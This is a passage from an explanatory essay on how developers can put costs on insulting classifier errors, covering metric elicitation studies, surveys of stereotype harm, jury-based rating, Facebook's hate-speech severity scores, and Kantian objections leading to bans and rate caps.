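In question 1, option A costs 5,000 and option B costs 281 × 50 + 1,380, or 15,430, so the person picks A. That answer would justify discarding more than half the range, but the published algorithm always discards exactly half. In question 4, option B costs 25 × 50 + 3,459, or 4,709, so the person picks B for the first time, accepting 25 insults. After twelve questions, the ratio must lie between about 42 and 63 to 1, and the middle of the range gives 50 to 1.

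### What the guarantees cover

These twelve questions make up seven rounds, which narrow the range to 1/128 of its original width. Ten more rounds would make it about a thousand times narrower, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no other method can do fundamentally better, which makes sense because an either-or answer can at best halve the possibilities.

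Their noise model allows a person to answer wrongly only when two options have nearly the same total cost. Question 10 is such a case, with costs of about 4,604 and 4,597. A wrong answer there would leave a range of 0.0078 to 0.0234, which still includes the right threshold. In general, the error in the result grows with the square root of the cost difference that the person can't detect.

These guarantees limit the error in the threshold, but even a small threshold error can produce a large error in the ratio when the ratio is extreme. If the true threshold is 0.125, an estimate that is 0.01 too high turns a ratio of 7 to 1 into 6.4 to 1. If the true ratio is 10,000 to 1, the threshold is about 0.0001, and the same error turns the ratio into about 98 to 1.

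The classifier also limits what the search can find. In the artificial dataset, every photo has at least a 0.67 percent chance of showing a person. Anyone with a ratio above about 148 to 1 would therefore want every photo labelled "person", so comparisons along the edge could not distinguish a ratio of 200 to 1 from one of 10,000 to 1.

The researchers also tested the method on real data, using simulated people whose costs they knew. They expressed the balance between the two costs as an angle, and with a dataset of 19,020 cases they recovered every cost function to within 0.11 radians. With an error that large, one can't tell a ratio of 9 to 1 from any higher ratio. The most lopsided cost function they tested on real data had a ratio of about 5.7 to 1.

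### More classes and several groups

Hiranandani's dissertation, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (2021), describes two versions for more than two classes. The version that needs fewer questions assumes sparsity, meaning that only the share of each class that the classifier gets right matters, not which wrong label it gives the rest. It compares the first class with each of the others in turn. In his simulations, it took 56 questions for three classes and 84 for four.

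The full version estimates a separate cost for every confusion. The edge of the achievable region can have flat stretches when there are many classes, so the search moves to a sphere inside the region and adjusts one angle at a time. The search took 320 questions for three classes and 704 for four. The sphere is centred on a classifier that guesses at random, so many questions may be about classifiers that no company would release.

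The sparse version is a poor fit for dignitary harm because, like a class weight, it can't single out the insulting error. But the full version is impractical for a photo app. By the dissertation's formula, 1,000 classes would take about 64 million questions, or 64 for every cost in the matrix. Asking for each cost directly would be much faster, even if the answers were less reliable.

A developer could instead assume that confusions fall into a few types, such as mistaking a person for an animal, a person for an object, or one animal for another. With five types, the same formula gives 256 questions. That is still a long session, and someone has to group the errors before asking anyone to compare them.

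Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extend the method to several social groups. Their cost function has three parts, which the search finds in order:

cost = (1 − *λ*) × (weighted overall error rates) + *λ* × (weighted gaps between groups)

The three parts are the weights on the overall error rates, the weights on the gaps in error rates between each pair of groups, and *λ*, the importance of the gaps. The groups must not overlap, and the researchers must know which group each person belongs to.

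This formula measures unequal treatment of groups, but not how much more an error insults one group than another. Each gap is an absolute difference, so its direction doesn't matter. Suppose one classifier puts the gorilla label on 3 in a million Black people and 1 in a million white people, and another does the reverse. If the two groups are equally common, the formula gives both classifiers the same cost, although the first is clearly worse. If both groups have a rate of 3 in a million, the gap is zero. To represent the insult, a developer would again have to split the class "person" by group.

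*Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) adds costs and rewards that apply to a classifier as a whole, such as the expense of collecting more training photos. These don't help distinguish one wrong label from another.

### The cancer study

Hiranandani's dissertation also reports a small study with real people. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) published it as *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* and describe it as the first implementation of the method. Ten subjects aged 25 to 28, all with or working towards graduate degrees, chose between computer systems for diagnosing breast cancer. The researchers created these systems by training a simple classifier on half of a 699-case dataset and varying its threshold. Each screen showed two systems' results for 100 patients as flow charts and bar charts, and subjects chose the one they would prefer their doctor to use.

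The search stopped when the range was no wider than 0.05. Six of the ten subjects ended with a ratio of 6 or 7 to 1, so they treated a missed cancer as 6 or 7 times as bad as a false alarm. Two had ratios of about 2 to 1 and two had 31 to 1. All ten subjects then answered 15 more questions with randomly chosen pairs. The inferred costs predicted between 87 and 100 percent of the choices for nine subjects and 73 percent for the tenth.

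The researchers acknowledge that they had no baseline, and a rough calculation suggests that simple rules would predict the choices well. They drew the random pairs from a circle around random guessing, so in about half of the pairs one system should have both fewer missed cancers and fewer false alarms. If the pairs were spread evenly, choosing the more accurate system would match the choices of a subject who consistently weighed a missed cancer seven times as heavily as a false alarm about 80 percent of the time. Always choosing the system that misses fewer cancers would match them about 95 percent of the time. Most subjects said they preferred the system with fewer missed cancers, although some also considered the number of false alarms. The test therefore gives only modest support to the particular ratios.

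The interviews support the idea behind the method more clearly. Every subject knew that missing a cancer was the worse error, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing two systems was easier than naming a ratio. They also asked for more information about what the errors would mean for patients, such as the financial and emotional burden of a false alarm. Their choices may therefore have depended on how they imagined those effects. This would be a greater problem with insults, whose seriousness depends on history.

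### Later tests

Yokota and Nakao (2025) ran the largest later test in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*. They asked 837 American crowdworkers to choose 20 times between two imaginary hiring models. Each question gave ten applicants' race and level of expertise, whether an employer had really hired them, and what each model predicted. The models disagreed about only two applicants. Yokota and Nakao chose the pairs of models at random instead of running a search, and estimated how much weight each worker put on seven measures of accuracy and fairness.

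The two largest clusters, with 377 and 368 people, differed over specificity, the share of unsuccessful applicants whom the model correctly rejects, and precision, the share of predicted hires who were actually hired. One cluster favoured specificity and gave little importance to precision, and the other did the reverse. Neither showed a clear preference about fairness. The remaining 92 people did, but they disagreed about which kind of fairness mattered.

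Some of the apparent disagreement between these clusters could come from estimation error, because seven weights are difficult to estimate from 20 choices and the measures overlap. For example, wrongly predicting that someone will be hired lowers both precision and specificity. The sample was also unusual, since 89 percent were white and nearly 95 percent said they had helped develop a machine learning model. Still, a developer who elicits costs from many people should expect several answers and will have to decide whose to use.

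In *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) infer how readily a person would accept a vague answer, such as "shirt or coat", to avoid a wrong one. They argue that non-experts struggle to compare abstract and possibly unrealistic matrices. Their algorithm instead asks the person to choose between two classifiers using real cases on which the classifiers differ. It picks cases until the set is balanced so that the choice roughly halves the remaining range of possible preferences. Across six datasets, no question needed more than 12 cases. But the users were simulated, and Lopes de Souza et al. say that errors with catastrophic consequences would require further elicitation.

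### The standard gamble and willingness to pay

Decision analysts have older ways to measure how bad an outcome is. In the standard gamble, a respondent chooses between a guaranteed outcome of middling value and a gamble that leads to either a better outcome or a worse one. The analyst varies the odds until the respondent has no preference.

For the photo app, the certain outcome could be a blank. The gamble is showing the label "gorilla", which is correct with probability 1 − *p* and insults a person with probability *p*. If the respondent is indifferent when *p* is one in 100,000, the insult is 100,000 times as bad as an unnecessary blank, the same ratio as in the earlier abstention example.

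The standard gamble suits this problem because the developer can use its indifference point directly as the app's limit for showing the label. Its question can also describe a particular photo, including who is in it and who will see the label, whereas a confusion matrix only counts errors.

A weakness of this method is that respondents have to think about very small probabilities. People tend to treat a chance of one in 100,000 either as zero or as much larger than it is. They are also often drawn to certainty for its own sake, and someone who chose the blank for that reason would seem to find the insult worse than they do.

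Willingness to pay uses money instead of odds. If someone would pay one cent to prevent a mislabelled gorilla and $100 to prevent an insult, the ratio is 10,000 to 1. A company can usefully compare these amounts with the price of better training data. However, the amounts depend on people's incomes, and they often rise very little when the number of harms rises a lot. People also tend to demand more in compensation for a loss than they would pay to prevent it. This difference could be large for an insult, because many people would resent being asked to pay for respect they think they are owed.

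Hiranandani and colleagues say that their method was inspired by research that infers preferences from purchases at posted prices. They couldn't apply that research directly because comparing classifiers involves no prices or purchases. Metric elicitation therefore avoids the problems of using money, but it shares some of the standard gamble's problems with small probabilities.

### Using the method for insults

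If a person's true ratio is 10,000 to 1, the questions that locate it must offer about 10,000 harmless errors in exchange for one insult. On a screen that shows results for 100 photos, as in the cancer study, both options would show zero insults. Hiranandani recommends a larger total, such as 10,000, so that close options look different, but even 10,000 is barely enough here.

A developer could show counts for a whole service. One option might have 10 insults and 200,000 mislabelled gorilla photos, and the other 20 insults and 100,000 mislabelled photos. Someone who chose the first would be treating an insult as more than 10,000 times as bad as a mislabelled gorilla photo. Counts are easier to read than rates of one in a million, though it is unclear how well people can weigh 100,000 gorilla photos against 10 insults.

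The search needs only a few questions if the developer drops the requirement that every option be achievable, because each answer can then halve the range of possible cost ratios on a logarithmic scale. For a range of 1 to 1,000,000, the first question would be whether one insult is worse than 1,000 harmless errors. Five answers would narrow the ratio to within a factor of about 1.5.

The developer could also break the comparison into smaller steps. If tagging wedding clothes as "costume" is 100 times as bad as an ordinary error, and the gorilla label is 100 times as bad as that, the overall ratio is 10,000 to 1. The developer then never has to judge an extreme ratio directly, but mistakes multiply. If both steps are too high by a factor of 3, the result is too high by a factor of 9. That is accurate enough for some decisions, such as removing the gorilla label, which would be justified even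 if the estimate were much further off.

Respondents also can't tell from a total such as "13 people called gorillas" who the 13 people were. A respondent may picture a blurry stranger in a costume, or a Black teenager whose classmates will see the label, and these call for very different costs. Splitting the counts by group would help, and so would showing individual cases, as Yokota and Nakao did. But with 12 photos, respondents can compare one insult with at most 11 harmless errors, so their choices can't show whether the cost ratio is 50 or 10,000. The best design probably combines a few examples, to make clear what the insult is, with a table of counts, to show how often it happens.

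Hiranandani and colleagues also suggest letting a population of users act as the oracle, by giving different users different classifiers and measuring their engagement. This would work badly for grave errors. An insult that affects one photo in a million would hardly change average engagement, and the company would have to expose people to the insult to measure it.

Finally, some respondents may refuse the trade and always choose the option with fewer insults, sometimes on moral principle. The algorithm can't record this refusal. With the cancer study's stopping rule, the range would shrink to between 0 and 1/32, and the search would return the midpoint, a ratio of 63 to 1. Someone who would not accept an insult to avoid any number of harmless errors would thus appear willing to accept one to avoid 64. A developer can catch this by adding a question with an absurdly large number of harmless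 errors on one side and by letting people decline to choose. If someone still refuses, the developer should record the refusal and leave that person's ratio out of any average.

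## Asking people how much an error harms them

A developer can describe an error to people and ask how much it harms them. Choices between classifiers show how someone weighs one kind of error against another, but that person may never suffer either. In *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked people about the harm from image search errors, using gender stereotypes as their test case. They found that people disagree about the harm, and that developers may need to disregard some of the strongest complaints.

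### Which errors people see as stereotypes

Fairness researchers often rely on their own intuitions about which associations are stereotypes. One well-known paper treated it as stereotyping when a model wrongly detected keyboards in photos of men. Wang and colleagues asked 80 Americans, half of them women, about the 80 kinds of object in COCO, a standard collection of labelled photos. Each person considered 20 objects and said whether American society associates them with men, with women or with neither. A majority of those asked about an object reported a stereotype for only 13 of the 80, including handbags and wine glasses for women and ties and trucks for men. Nobody reported one for 18 others, including carrots, traffic lights and keyboards.

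Statistical measures were a poor substitute for asking people which objects are stereotypes. Some researchers measure "bias amplification", which occurs when a model exaggerates a link between an object and a gender in its training data. Wang and colleagues checked whether the objects with the most measured bias were the ones people call stereotypes. On COCO, two such measures identified 7 and 6 of the 13 stereotyped objects. On Open Images, a collection with 600 kinds of object, most respondents saw a stereotype in 249. The measures identified 124 and 120 of these, or about half, while a random selection would have found about 41 percent. One measure also classed ovens as biased towards men, although respondents associate them with women. Training a model to score better on that measure could make it wrongly detect ovens in photos of women more often.

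### Changed beliefs and felt harm

Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways a stereotyped error can do harm. Pragmatic harm is a change for the worse in people's beliefs about a group, their attitudes towards it or their behaviour. Experiential harm is the bad feeling an error causes, which Wang and colleagues use to measure dignitary harm.

To test for pragmatic harm, they showed 600 people a mock search page and asked them to imagine it came from their own phone. The page displayed eight photos, three of which were wrong. In one version, the search was for "oven" and the three wrong photos showed women. In another, the wrong photos showed men. A third version used the same photos as the first but changed the search word to "bowl", which has no strong link to either gender. (The five correct photos contained both an oven and a bowl.) Other participants saw equivalent pages about hair dryers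 and toothbrushes.

The participants then estimated who uses such objects more and who tends to be the homemaker, rated women's warmth and competence, and answered questions about their feelings towards women and about sexist attitudes. They also tagged and captioned new photos, as paid data labellers do. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, Wang and colleagues found no significant change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, although they had expected the stereotyped errors to have an effect.

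This is fairly weak evidence that such errors don't change beliefs. Participants saw three errors on one page, while a stereotype builds up over years. With 200 people per condition, a study has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, and a smaller chance after adjustment, so it could easily miss a slight effect. Earlier experiments with biased search results for occupations found slight effects on beliefs.

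Felt harm was easier to detect. In one study, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found different errors, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In a second, 300 people rated errors involving 60 objects from Open Images by how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed they felt. Some errors reinforced a stereotype (an oven wrongly detected on a woman), some violated one (an oven on a man) and some were neutral. The table shows how much worse people rated the reinforcing errors, in points on the scale:

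| Comparison | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study: reinforcing against neutral | 0.62 | 1.06 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| First study: reinforcing against violating | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Second study: reinforcing against neutral | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Second study: reinforcing against violating | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.25 | −0.34 |

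The overall figure of 0.62 describes neither group well, since it is the midpoint between the women's and men's figures. The ratings are also limited as evidence, because each participant rated all the kinds of error, so many could probably guess the study's purpose, and because reading about an error differs from finding it in one's own photos.

The two findings concern separate parts of an error's cost in a cost matrix. An error can degrade the person it concerns without changing anyone's mind about women, so the lack of pragmatic harm doesn't justify lowering the dignitary cost, though it does weaken the case for adding a cost for spreading prejudice, at least when people see the error only once.

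### Lipstick on a man

In the last row of the table, men rated errors that violate a stereotype as worse than errors that reinforce one. To find out why, Wang and colleagues separated the 13 stereotyped objects that people can wear, such as lipstick, necklaces and football helmets, from the other 27. For the non-wearable objects, men rated the two kinds of error about equally, and women rated the reinforcing errors 0.49 points worse. For the wearable objects, ratings of the violating errors relative to the reinforcing ones were higher by 0.94 points among men and 0.69 among women. These figures imply that, for wearable objects, men rated the violating errors about 0.97 points worse than the reinforcing ones, and women rated them about 0.2 points worse.

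Wang and colleagues read this mainly as a reaction to items such as lipstick on men. They suggest that it may reflect "precarious manhood", the idea that men must keep proving their masculinity and so feel threatened when something casts doubt on it, or transphobia, in the form of discomfort when someone's clothing or make-up doesn't match their perceived gender. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither. The analysis of wearable objects was also exploratory, because the researchers had not registered it in advance. It pools nine items associated with women and four associated with men, so the figures also include reactions to items such as football helmets on women.

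### Whether to discount a complaint

If men's reaction to lipstick comes from threatened masculinity or transphobia, Wang and colleagues think developers should give it less weight. Developers therefore can't set priorities from reported harm alone. The case resembles the photo app that wrongly tags a straight man as gay. Setting a high cost for wrongly detecting lipstick on a man would imply that it is shameful for a man to look feminine.

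But somebody has to decide which complaints come from prejudice, and that person's values will shape the costs. A developer with traditional views on gender could use the same reasoning to dismiss women's irritation at the oven error as oversensitivity. The ratings can't settle the argument, because they record how bad people felt and not why.

Discounting ratings by group would also discount some that should count in full. A transgender man might object to a false "lipstick" tag because it misgenders him, not because he finds femininity shameful. The study recorded only whether participants identified as men or women, so we couldn't tell his rating from that of a man who does find femininity shameful.

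The raw ratings still aren't neutral, because a developer who uses them unadjusted adopts the respondents' values, including their prejudices. It seems better to discount particular reasons than particular groups, which means asking people to explain their ratings. Earlier in the project, Wang and colleagues asked people why a stereotype was harmful. Some respondents objected to linking women with dining tables because it puts pressure on women to cook, and others because it makes people look down on men who cook. A developer could publish a rule for which reasons count and calculate the error costs with and without the discount. If the app behaves the same way in both cases, people don't need to agree on which reasons should count.

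### Why a stricter threshold for sensitive labels is not enough

A common remedy is to require higher confidence before showing a sensitive label, as Facebook did in its image descriptions for blind users. Wang and colleagues consider this insufficient because the harm depends on who is labeled as well as on the label.

Suppose a false "oven" tag has a cost of 10 on a photo of a woman and 1 on a photo of a man, and a missing tag always has a cost of 1. By the expected-cost rule, the app should show "oven" above 91 percent confidence for women and above 50 percent for men. Using one threshold for everyone would either hide many correct tags on photos of men for little benefit, if set at 91 percent, or show too many insulting tags on photos of women, if set at 50 percent. A strict threshold also removes errors that violate the stereotype, and Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that these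 errors do some good by counteracting it.

They recommend methods that take group membership into account, and describe separate costs for different errors as a simplified starting point. But separate thresholds for women and men would require the app to guess each person's gender, and women would have more trouble than men finding their own photos of ovens.

### Five ratings and five costs

Before a developer can combine people's ratings, the ratings have to become costs. On a scale that stops at 9, no error can score more than nine times as high as an error rated 1, whereas the gorilla example used a ratio of 10,000 to 1. The trade-off questions used in metric elicitation could supply a conversion. Suppose they indicate that every two points on the scale multiply the cost by ten:

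cost = 10^(rating/2)

An error rated 0 then costs 1, and an error rated 8 costs 10,000.

Suppose five people rate how much the tag "costume" harms them when it is applied to a photo of a religious group's wedding clothes. Two belong to the group and answer 8 and 6. The other three answer 2, 1 and 0.

| Method | Combined rating | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five ratings | 3.4 | 50 |
| Average with each member of the group counted twice | 4.4 | 164 |
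| Panel of both members and one other person | 5 | 316 |
| Average of the five people's separate costs | – | 2,203 |
| Maximum | 8 | 10,000 |

The same five answers produce costs that differ by a factor of 200, depending on how they are combined. If leaving the photo untagged costs 0.1, using the plain average lets the app show "costume" when the risk of an insult is below one in 500. Using the maximum lowers that limit to one in 100,000.

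A plain average of ratings falls as the affected group's share shrinks, just as a cost averaged over everyone in users' photos does. If the survey had 100 respondents, with the same two members of that group and 98 others whose average rating was 1, the cost would be less than 4.

The result also depends on whether the developer averages the ratings before or after converting them to costs. If harms to different people add up, the developer should average the separate costs, which gives the average harm per respondent. But one person contributes 10,000 of the 11,014 points in that sum, so a single careless answer could distort the average badly. Averaging the ratings first is more stable, but it understates a serious harm that only a few people suffer.

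Using the maximum rating as an error's cost protects even the smallest group, and the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to it. This method fails in large surveys. If one respondent in 100 gives the top rating to everything, a survey of 500 people has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. Every error then has the highest possible cost, so the costs are uniform again.

Giving more weight to the affected group makes sense for "costume", since the other three people are rating an insult that can't be aimed at them. The developer could ignore their answers, which would raise the combined rating to 7 and the cost to about 3,162. For lipstick on a man, however, the affected group is men, and extra weight would amplify the reports that Wang and colleagues want to discount. A developer therefore has to decide what the complaint is about before applying this rule.

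### Chosen panels

The panel in the table follows a method that Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed in *Jury Learning* for toxic online comments, where people often disagree about what is toxic. In their dataset, 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five ratings per comment. In 36 percent of cases, two people who rated the same comment disagreed about whether it was toxic at all. The usual practice is to merge such ratings into one label, which tends to reflect the largest group.

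Gordon and colleagues instead train a model to predict how each individual rater would judge a new comment. A developer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, split evenly among four ethnic groups. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of the 100 averages. In the "costume" example, the third seat can go to any of the three outsiders, so the possible averages are 5.33, 5 and 4.67, and the median is 5.

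In a simple case like this, a panel is just another way of weighting people. Counting each member of the religious group three times would also give a combined rating of 5. But a list of seats is easier to publish and argue about than a set of weights. The developer can change the jury with the subject, for example by filling half the seats with women when a comment is about women. For a demeaning pairing, this is more useful than one fixed panel for every tag. The software can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision.

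Predicting each rater's answers worked considerably better than predicting one answer for everyone. The average error was 0.61 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.90 for a standard model. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given each rater's groups but not their identity had an error of 0.81, so people in the same group evidently differ a good deal.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design a jury for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-white members was 2.9 times that of the original pool of raters, which was 74 percent white. On average, the juries reversed about 14 percent of the standard model's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the raters more than usual. This shows that the choice of jury can matter, but not that the new decisions were better. Some of the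 reversals may have come from the more accurate model rather than the new jurors.

The method needs personal details about every rater, such as sexual orientation. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a company might use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. The jurors never see the new comment or discuss it. In the case of lipstick on a man, a developer could choose jurors who don't find femininity shameful, but that choice requires the same value judgment as discounting the complaints.

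### Facebook's severity scores

Facebook has used severity scores for hate speech on a large scale. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020), in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, described internal documents obtained by The Washington Post about a project called WoW, for "worst of the worst". Before the project, the company's systems had treated "White people are stupid" the same as antisemitic or racist slurs. One way the project assessed severity was to give types of attack numerical scores weighted by perceived harm. Removing "Gay people are disgusting" would then take priority over "Men are pigs".

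The Washington Post's *Facebook’s race-blind practices around hate speech* (2021) reports that Facebook studied perceived harm in 2019 by asking more than 10,000 users to rate 75 hateful posts. Of the ten posts they rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. The team also visited white conservatives in Southern states, because it expected executives to ask about their views, and found that they broadly agreed about the worst posts. The method of combining answers may therefore matter less for the gravest errors than it does for "costume".

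According to a document from April 2020, about 90 percent of the hate speech subject to removal on Facebook expressed contempt, disgust or the like towards white people and men, though the period it covers is unclear. The researchers blamed rules that ignored who the target was and software that was better at finding common, mild insults than rare, severe ones. Facebook had also barred the software from deleting many slurs automatically, because it couldn't detect when members of a group were using them among themselves.

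The researchers proposed that the software delete only attacks on the five groups at greatest risk according to users' ratings, plus threats of violence against anyone. In February 2020 Joel Kaplan, Facebook's vice president for global public policy, and other leaders rejected most of the plan. The plan would have ended the automatic deletion of attacks on women and Mexicans, and a document written for Kaplan warned that "conservative partners" might object. A Facebook spokesman said the full plan would have reduced automatic removals of hate speech such as statements that women are inferior.

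The executives did approve one part. The software stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans, which Dwoskin and colleagues put at roughly 10,000 fewer deletions a day. Users could still report such comments. Facebook in effect lowered the cost it assigned to leaving up a mild insult without raising the cost of leaving up a severe one. The change spares posts like "men are pigs" and posts by Black users about racism that the software had misclassified as hate speech, but it doesn't help the software detect the slurs it was missing.

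The company, now called Meta, still ranks hate speech by severity. Its *Hateful Conduct* policy bans two tiers of attack, defined mainly by the type of attack rather than the group targeted. Tier 1 includes slurs and comparisons with animals, and Tier 2 includes insults and calls for exclusion. The policy doesn't give either tier a numerical weight. Race and sex are protected characteristics for everybody, so the rules also cover white people and men. But the Tier 1 examples include demeaning comparisons of specific groups, such as Black people with apes and Jewish people with rats, so the rules do take history into account.

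Politics also influences Meta's hate speech policy. Tier 2 generally bans calling a protected group mentally ill, but Schneider (2025) points out in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* that the January 2025 rewrite explicitly allows claims that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. Meta justifies the exception by citing "political and religious discourse", not evidence about how much the insult hurts.

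For posts that need human review, Meta considers severity, how fast a post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Multiplying such factors would give roughly an expected cost, but Meta's description, last updated in November 2024, includes no formula. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes experiments with more advanced AI systems meant to catch more of the severe violations, while people continue to write the policies.

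In January 2025, Meta moved from searching for hateful content generally towards waiting for users to report it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Meta denies that its policy changes that year fueled a rise in antisemitic content. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The rise alone doesn't show whether looser rules, weaker enforcement or something else caused it. Relying on reports is also a way of combining people's judgments of harm. It favours people who see a post and are willing to complain, so a racist joke goes unreported in a Facebook group where everyone enjoys it.

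## Costs, caps and prohibitions

A cost matrix must include a number for how bad an insult is. Some people would object to any finite number, because it implies that enough correctly sorted gorilla photos could make up for calling a person a gorilla. If they are right, a developer needs something other than a cost, such as banning the label or limiting how often the error may happen.

### Price and dignity

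The objection goes back at least to Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant holds that in an ideal community of rational beings, everything has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, and a dignity if it has no equivalent. In his view, skill and hard work have a market price, while humanity has dignity in so far as it is capable of morality. He argues that bringing dignity into "computation or comparison" with price violates its holiness. A cost matrix that compares insults with missing labels looks like such a computation.

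Raising the cost assigned to errors that harm dignity may not be enough. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that dignity is a status that calls for respect, rather than a value that people promote by bringing about more of it. If dignity were an infinite value, no mere thing could outweigh it, but one person's dignity could still be traded against another's, and it would be right to demean one person to spare two. Bader cites Robert Nozick's remark that Kant would then have told people to minimise the use of humanity as a mere means, which isn't what Kant wrote.

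Similarly, Article 1 of the *Basic Law*, Germany's constitution, declares human dignity inviolable. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a power to shoot down hijacked aircraft where innocent people were on board. DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006) quotes the court's president as saying that the protection of dignity "is strict and an infringement is not permissible".

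A later case involved nearly the same insult as the Google label. According to The African Courier's *Germany*, a man lost his job after addressing a Black colleague with monkey noises during a works council meeting, and claimed the dismissal violated his freedom of expression. The Federal Constitutional Court (2020) rejected the claim, holding that human dignity is "not open to any balancing" with other fundamental rights.

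Both cases concern deliberate acts, so the court didn't have to decide how much risk of an accidental insult a company may run. A rule against weighing insults against other interests doesn't settle how careful people must be to avoid accidental ones. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) observe that nobody has yet worked out how to assess risks to dignity from such systems. They think some rights should allow no trade-offs, and worry that a numerical scale suggests a right can be limited by a certain percentage. But they concede that zero risk is mostly unachievable.

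### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

Many people react much as Kant did. In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied values that people refuse to trade off against anything else, especially money. People with such values tend to get angry at the thought of a trade-off and deny that one is necessary. They also tend to be insensitive to quantity, so a small violation seems as bad to them as a large one. That insensitivity would be a poor guide for software, because an app that insults a thousand people is surely worse than an app that insults one.

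In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could either pay for a boy's life-saving transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. Participants disapproved if he chose the other needs. They also thought less of him if he saved the boy after long deliberation than if he did so at once. When he had to choose between two boys' lives, they thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time. Tetlock calls the comparison of a life with money a taboo trade-off.

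These studies are evidence about what people condemn, and people can be wrong. But a company that announced that it counts one insulting label as equal to 10,000 missing labels should expect outrage, even if the ratio made its app more careful than its competitors' apps. That gives the company a motive not to state the ratio, which protects its reputation but does not protect the people in the photos.

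In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) found that people who claimed to hold a value absolutely would often accept a trade-off if the harm was small or unlikely enough. A photo app involves this kind of trade-off because the probability of an insult on any one photo is usually tiny.

### Deciding how much evidence is enough

Any app that labels photos of people will occasionally insult someone, because a company can't remove every useful label, such as "dog", that might demean a person. A company that keeps such a label has to decide how sure the software must be before showing it.

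Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that accepting a hypothesis always involves values. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He thought people should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

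Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. Russell similarly distinguishes classifiers that supply probabilities from classifiers that post labels. Jeffrey's reply may excuse the people who train a classifier, but somebody still has to write the rule that turns its probabilities into labels.

Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that the consequences of error also matter at earlier stages of research. In one of her examples, the study of dioxin and cancer in rats, pathologists disagreed about whether the same tissue slides showed tumours. Someone had to decide how to classify the borderline slides, and a mistake in either direction could affect public health. Photo app developers face a similar choice when deciding whether to include blurry or badly lit portraits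 in the test set. If they leave these out, the measured rate of insults will probably be too low.

Any threshold for showing a label implies a cost ratio, so a developer who refuses to name a cost is still making the trade-off. The people in the photos face the same risk whether or not the developer believes in that ratio.

### Unbounded costs and strict orderings

A developer who accepts Kant's objection might make the cost unbounded. Let a correct "gorilla" label be worth 1 more than a blank, let an insult cost *K*, and let *r* be the chance that the photo shows a person. Showing the label is worthwhile only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

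(1 − *r*) × 1 > *r* × *K*, or *K* < (1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk *r* is one in a million, the cost *K* must be below 999,999. The limit is finite for every risk above zero, so an unbounded cost always exceeds it. Since classifiers never report a risk of exactly zero, an unbounded cost amounts to a ban, like Google's removal of the label or a rule that a chatbot must never use a certain word.

An infinite cost also makes different risks impossible to compare, because a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite cost has the same expected cost as a 50% chance. This is a problem when every option is risky, including leaving the description blank. For example, a tool that describes photos to blind people may demean a religious group by calling its wedding clothes a "costume", or may erase the group by leaving the clothes out. If the developer gives both errors an infinite cost, every option has an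 infinite expected cost and the rule can't choose between them.

A strict ordering avoids this problem. The app chooses the output with the lowest risk of a grave error and considers ordinary costs only to break ties, so it can prefer a one-in-a-billion risk to an even chance. But exact ties are rare when every option carries some risk, so ordinary costs would almost never matter. The app would accept any amount of inconvenience to reduce the risk from 0.00101 to 0.00100. When a blank carries no risk, a strict ordering has the same effect as a ban. Bader's objection also applies to a strict ordering, because minimising the number of affronts still trades one person's dignity against another's.

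If the developer softens the ordering by treating any risk below one in a million as zero, small risks can still add up. A service that showed the label on a billion photos, each with a risk just under that limit, could insult almost 1,000 people without breaking the rule. Limiting how often the error happens across all photos makes more sense.

### Rate caps

A rate cap is an upper limit on how often a given error may occur. The standard method for two classes is Neyman–Pearson classification, which minimizes the rate of one type of error while keeping the rate of the other below a chosen limit. The developer has to choose the limit but doesn't have to assign a cost to the capped error.

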